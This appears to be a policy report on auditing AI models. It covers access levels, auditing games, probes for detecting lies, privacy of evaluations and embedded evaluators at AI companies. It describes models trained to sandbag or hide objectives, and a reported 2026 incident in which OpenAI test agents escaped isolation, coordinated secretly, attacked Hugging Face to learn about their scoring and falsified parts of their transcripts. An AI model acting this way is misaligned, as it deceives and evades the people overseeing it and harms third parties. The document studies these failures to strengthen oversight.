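Auditors with only black-box access can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that it never does. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token requests. Auditors have to guess which to try and are likely to miss a failure that depends on an odd string of characters or a secret trigger phrase. White-box access lets them use the model's gradients to search for such inputs far more efficiently. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the best attacks on closed models were first found through white-box searches on open models.

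Casper and colleagues give sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of a problem that is hard to rule out. An auditor might worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Black-box tests can compare its answers in many conversations, but the next conversation could still be different. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't base its answers on them. This is stronger evidence than a list of fair answers, though the classifier may have been too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

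Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden. This training often teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge intact, and researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who only sends requests may conclude that the model can't help with an attack, even though someone who stole the weights could soon fine-tune it to help.

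Documents and data help auditors decide where to look. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers all had similar backgrounds, auditors can test for biases they might have passed on. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of internal tests let auditors avoid repeating work and concentrate on what the developer didn't try.

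In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur give a better defence of black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider it the minimum that any audit needs, because it provides direct evidence of what a particular system does. It also works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the developer gives auditors and customers the same version and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. A black-box auditor has trouble checking either condition.

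### Auditing games

Researchers can measure the value of access with an auditing game, in which one team hides a problem in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only an API did not. This result supports deeper access, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

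In a later game, the same auditors received different kinds of access in turn. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project by Britain's AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their true ability in tests. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

A "red team" prepared five models. It trained two to "sandbag", or do badly on certain tests, unless the request contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that could arouse suspicion. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to find the two sandbagging models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each of them was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident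 that any of the others was.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations with probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 correct answers from Claude Opus 4.1. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its final score was two out of five, below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

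Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator who wants to know the most a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. The regulator needs the higher score, and can get it with access to fine-tune the model.

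Taylor and colleagues warn that passwords may produce a kind of sandbagging that is unusually easy to remove. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be harder to retrain. The study covered ten models, including five in a practice game, and had one blue team. In the second phase, the team also had more time with models it already knew, so some of the improvement may not have come from access.

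### When internal access didn't help

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

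Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and in each, another AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned the replies in bulk. The best gave the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. The second had the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the target's reply (51.6%). When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques were no better than conversation.

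Tools that examined or altered activations had mixed results. On the easier models that had been taught their hidden behaviour through documents describing it, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations. One tool, meant to shift the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

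This is evidence against the idea that more access always produces a better audit, but it doesn't show that internal access is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes ignored a useful tool, failed to separate a real signal from noise or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. The result also gives developers an easy way to help auditors. Without revealing any weights, they can let auditors enter raw text and write the start of the model's reply, neither of which an ordinary chat window allows.

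### Access, queries and computing power

An auditor needs access to the model, enough queries, and enough computing power to analyse the answers, though debates about audits usually concern only access. Goyal and colleagues varied all three at once. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that did the auditor's job using only those resources, and measured how well it performed on new cases. They measured access by the number of layers the probe received as input, counting back from the output, and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times to allow for chance.

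| Task | Models tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
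| Detect lies | Four large language models | The first internal layer adds 0.13 | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

#### Fairness

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups:

Δ = |average decision for group A − average decision for group B|

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The probe estimated the gap using between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the model's internal layers barely helped, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions, which a black-box auditor already sees.

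The number of queries matters more because it determines how precisely an auditor can measure a gap between groups. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the gap can be as large as √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10, so even a gap of 0.15 could be partly chance. With 5,000 queries per group, that maximum falls to 0.01. An auditor studying discrimination should therefore ask first for a higher query limit. The bias study by Salinas and colleagues likewise needed only GPT-4's answers.

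#### Substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. A lender could hide discrimination this way, by answering a query about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant whom the model approved. The researchers made the fraud hard to notice by substituting a query close to the original.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With access only to yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more detail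 about the query the model had actually processed.

A developer willing to substitute answers might also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues think faking activations convincingly is harder than changing a yes to a no, but the auditor would need many samples and a sophisticated probe to detect the fakes. An auditor who runs the model on trusted computers wouldn't have to rely on the developer's numbers.

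#### Lies

The third task used language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered incorrectly under that instruction but correctly without it. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

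Access to the internal layer nearest the output produced most of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Full access improved the result much more for Mistral's model than for Google's Gemma, because the text of the reply alone gave a score of only 0.78 on Mistral's model but 0.91 on Gemma.

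The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had expressed a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type of lie, the probes did no better than guessing, and more access reduced their scores. More training transcripts often lowered their scores too, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the original lies. This is a serious problem for a regulator, who can't know in advance what form a model's deception will take.

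#### Trading one resource for another

Two resources are interchangeable if an auditor can trade some of one for some of the other and get equally good results. Goyal and colleagues draw this as a curve connecting all the combinations that produce the same score.

How far more queries or transcripts can make up for less access depends on the task. In the fairness test, a modest number of extra queries could replace all internal access. For lies told by Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for missing internal layers, but for the four models on average, even 30 times as many transcripts did not. In the substitution test, no number of queries could make up for seeing only decisions. A company that refuses to share its model's internals could therefore offer more queries, but the auditor should accept only for questions that queries can answer.

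Charnock and colleagues see similar room for trade-offs when an evaluation is short. For instance, token probabilities give reliable results from fewer samples. But they don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator who has read all the developer's documents.

#### How far the results apply

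The classifiers in the first two tasks each have five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. The language models are much more realistic, but all four are open-weight and none is at the frontier. The researchers also knew which replies were lies, so they could train their probes on labelled examples. An auditor investigating a closed model would first have to obtain such examples.

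The scores are lower bounds on what each set of resources can achieve, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same access. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so a single attempt with the same probe would usually score lower. The exact exchange rates are therefore little use for writing a law. The difference between the tasks is better supported, because it also follows from what each test is trying to measure. It suggests that a regulator should first decide what question an audit should answer, then specify the access, queries and computing power needed.

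### What could go wrong

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and some of the risks exist even when outsiders can only use an API. Outsiders can train a rival model on the answers, as MiniMax did with Claude on a large scale. Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders can extract some of a model's training data, which may include copyrighted books or personal information. Token probabilities reveal more, and Carlini's group used them to work out part of two OpenAI models.

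An auditor who can see activations may be able to reconstruct the weights. Suppose one step in a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to give y = Wx. Each pair of x and y gives a set of equations for W. If x has 8,000 numbers, about 8,000 sufficiently different pairs are enough in principle to solve for the whole table. Each token the model processes gives one pair, and a long document contains that many tokens. Casper and colleagues give a similar warning and conclude that withholding the file of weights isn't enough to prevent copying. The developer also has to control how much internal data leaves its computers.

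An audit can expose valuable secrets besides a model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned such a method from an audit could save a great deal of money. Training data can include users' private material, and European data protection law may restrict sharing it with an auditor. Details of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

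Some secrecy is harder to defend because it can hide what an audit should be able to uncover. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may withhold their datasets to conceal poor handling of data, or keep model versions vague so that they can give evaluators a safer version and customers a more useful one.

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor may be less dangerous than an employee, since companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. If 500 employees already have access and auditors are no more likely to leak than employees, adding five auditors increases the expected number of leaks by at most 1%. The argument is weaker if auditors take files back to offices with poor security. A developer can also discipline its own staff more easily than outside auditors.

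Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

1. **Technical limits.** The auditor studies the model through a special interface, so the weights never leave the developer's computers. In one proposed version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Researchers are still working out how to make such interfaces flexible enough for a thorough audit without exposing the model.
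2. **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the developer's premises on supervised machines. On-site work of this kind is common in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person.
3. **Legal duties.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. American law imposes such rules on financial auditors and lets regulators enforce them.

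Charnock and colleagues suggest adding temporary accounts, a log of everything the evaluator opens and a staff member to coordinate the work. These measures take employees' time, which may be scarcest just before a release. Charnock and colleagues still consider the problems manageable at Level 2, and want companies to reserve full internal access mainly for large jumps in capability or for when better privacy tools exist.

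### Evaluators have secrets too

Almost all of these safeguards protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection as well, and call the combined problem one of mutual privacy. They define it using sets. Let P be the information that one party wants to hide from the other, and R the information that a party needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, both have a problem when neither of these overlaps is empty:

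- P(M) ∩ R(E): what the owner wants to hide and the evaluator needs
- P(E) ∩ R(M): what the evaluator wants to hide and the owner needs

The first overlap can include training data, activations and details of the model's design. The second can include the test questions, because a developer may want to watch an evaluator work to check that it is keeping to the agreed tests and protecting the information it receives.

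Evaluators hide their test questions partly because the questions could end up in training data. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from companies' APIs. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain information that could help an attacker.

The third reason is that developers could tailor a model to the test. If an evaluator measures only how many dangerous requests a filter catches, a developer who knows this can get a perfect score by making the filter block every request, even though that would make the product useless. Unlike Volkswagen, an AI developer would not need software to recognise a test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and could switch to another version of the model.

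Some companies promise certain customers not to store their requests. It is unclear whether evaluators get the same promise, and they have no way to verify that a company keeps it. Evaluators also have little power to insist on better terms, because companies take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

However, keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can make the evaluation worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Outsiders also need a way to judge how good an evaluator's tests are. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer more access or information without seeing the tests, and that an independent body could accredit evaluators. They also think greater independence may be worth the time evaluators might waste rediscovering what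 the developer already knows.

### How ready are the solutions?

| Method | Whom it protects | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| API with a promise not to store requests | Mainly the developer | Available to some customers, but they can't check it |
| Secure room at the developer | Mainly the developer | Routine in other industries |
| Neutral intermediary | Both, if it is trustworthy | Needs no new technology, but developers would lose some control |
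| Zero-knowledge proofs | The developer | Research demonstrations |
| Secure enclaves | Both, in part | A working demonstration with important limits |
| Proof that an API operator keeps no logs | The evaluator | Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on it in 2025 |

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model achieved a certain score without disclosing the model's weights. Existing proposals assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's questions.

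A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that can process data without letting the machine's owner read it. The developer could load the model, the evaluator could load the questions, and only the results would come out. Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, but their version could run only standard tests and disclosed the model's architecture to the evaluator. It also required every party to be online at the same time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought privacy tools needed to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for large models.

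A neutral intermediary could solve the problem with existing technology. The developer would send its model and the evaluator would send its questions to an organisation they both trusted, which would run the tests and give each side only the information it needed. A government testing centre with secure computers could do this, but developers would have to hand over their most valuable property. They might also worry about other uses of the model if the same government's intelligence agencies were interested in its hacking capabilities.

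Bucknall and colleagues suggest two easier steps. Developers could share token probabilities under contracts that forbid using them to reconstruct the model. They could also give every version of a model a public identification number, which need not reveal anything about how the model works. Evaluators could then name the exact version they tested, and customers could see whether they were using the same one. Until someone develops a cryptographic way to verify the number, both groups would have to trust the developer to use the right one.

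## What do outside evaluators see when a company lets them in?

Evaluators inside a company can see far more than anyone with an API account. They have examined the full written reasoning of AI agents and test scores for unreleased models, and they have questioned the staff responsible. But the developer decides whom to admit, and it can keep some of what they learn out of their published reports. Anthropic now gives one group of evaluators broad access and lets them publish without its approval, while OpenAI limits its evaluators to a narrower set of agreed subjects. Regulators and universities get conclusions they could not have reached themselves, but they often can't see the evidence behind them.

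### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test would score them.

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to investigate the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. According to Goyal and colleagues, nobody else from outside investigated the incident.

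The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be added and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one.

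OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also could not send requests to the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

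The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the API credits it used in the investigation.

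### What six days established

The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand the scoring program more than to steal answers. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They could fake the result, but they expected a second check of their transcripts to disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check. Hugging Face could see from its own records what the agents did on its computers, but could not have learned this motive from them.

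Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, while experimenting with ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small-scale, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. Anyone who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider whether the AI could have altered them.

The extra visits were very useful. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and found 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. On that visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

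To check whether the larger collection was complete, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if they had found the source of all 100 messages, about 3% of the messages could still have come from agents outside the collection.

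### Too much for three people to read

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens each, the collection would total 1.3 billion. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to finish it.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They were also too charitable to the agents under investigation. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change an innocent description, but the analysis did not make clear that the description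 was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators were examining the evidence with one of the models under investigation. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers might have been a reasonable second check, even if it was less capable.

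### What they could not find out

The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In July, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident would involve. According to The Decoder, it could take weeks or months, and investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. They would also try to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is hard to test without being able to run the model.

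Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has less reason to worry about this because it does not need an airline's permission.

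METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let their devices leave the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

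### Promises in September

Earlier evaluations had also depended on companies' approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' full reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

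The accord is voluntary, so outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. A company could also keep a promise to work with evaluators by allowing a short assessment of one narrow question, which is much easier than giving them an employee's access.

### METR at Anthropic

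On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working with access close to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on AI risks.

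METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto. Anthropic can still have some information removed, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture. METR can then describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

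METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels:

- Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, at the highest level, has access close to an employee's.

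The label "independent evaluator" therefore covers some organisations that Anthropic can stop from publishing and others that it cannot. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, calling them a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements at length. They set out the most detailed terms for Apollo, a research group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six Apollo staff will spend four months working within OpenAI, assessing four claims:

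1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

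A stricter rule applies to information from employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded deceptive answers. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or if Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistakes and rumours, but the engineer's account could stay private if OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo has no other evidence. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

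Apollo also needs to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee could learn about a problem that nobody had thought to mention to an assessor. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

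METR will examine misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run and study checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. But OpenAI described the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

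The other two assessors have different roles. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after post-training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's September promise.

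| Arrangement in 2026 | Who picks the questions | What evaluators can see | Who can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and the investigators | Transcripts, agents' messages, some staff | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave API credits |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | METR, subject to narrow redactions | METR's donors |
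| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Apollo, after redactions | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | METR; redaction terms unclear | METR's donors |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Focus on monitoring and debugging training | Models' internal workings | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's staff | Unclear |
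| Transluce at OpenAI | Focus on OpenAI's behaviour tests | Approved models, documents and staff | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why work inside the company?

Apollo Research's list of its work, *Scheming research*, includes a piece calling for outside assessments of training runs. The argument for them is that a test of the final checkpoint can come too late. It may show that a model behaves well, but not whether training taught it to be honest or only to recognise and pass the test. Earlier checkpoints and a record of what the developer rewarded can help tell these apart. If evaluators find a problem during training, the developer can also fix it before staff start relying on the model.

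The Hugging Face incident strengthens this case because OpenAI said it never intended to release the main model involved, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to that model.

Evaluators can also learn things about a company that testing a single model would not show. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its results on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the new programme for embedded evaluators. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

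METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Outsiders without Anthropic's records could not have ruled out computation so confidently. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without help, so this figure deserves much less weight than the test scores.

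Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could explain the recent gains as a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. In this case, access to the unreleased models could change a policymaker's view of how much time there was to prepare.

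### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, partly answers this in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) by stressing the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. The Hugging Face investigation had expert staff and a great deal of material, but it was still hard for others to repeat because outsiders cannot read the 1,300 transcripts and even OpenAI's researchers cannot run the main model.

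METR's November study has a similar problem. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. METR said the public version also lacks some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers can compare METR's estimate of recent progress with public test scores, but they have to rely much more on its judgement about what will happen next.

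McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up their research, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second concern is a serious reason to withhold the details from competitors and the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

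### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most. It relies on donations and takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies have given METR access and tokens. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That sum is about seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre, although METR may spend it over several years.

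Companies do not pay METR, but it still depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams, according to Mother Jones. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and its assessors have published.

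Commercial ties could create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal shows some independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

AI companies feared that evaluators would take confidential information to rivals, according to an October Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, could also be a target for thieves. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping evaluators on company computers reduces this risk, but also makes it easier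 for the company to see what the evaluators are doing.

### Three dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the Journal's report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

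Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Journal did not link the dismissals to that work. A week later, however, Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

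The three researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns, which OpenAI denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, but that it did not explain in detail what the researchers had done. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence.

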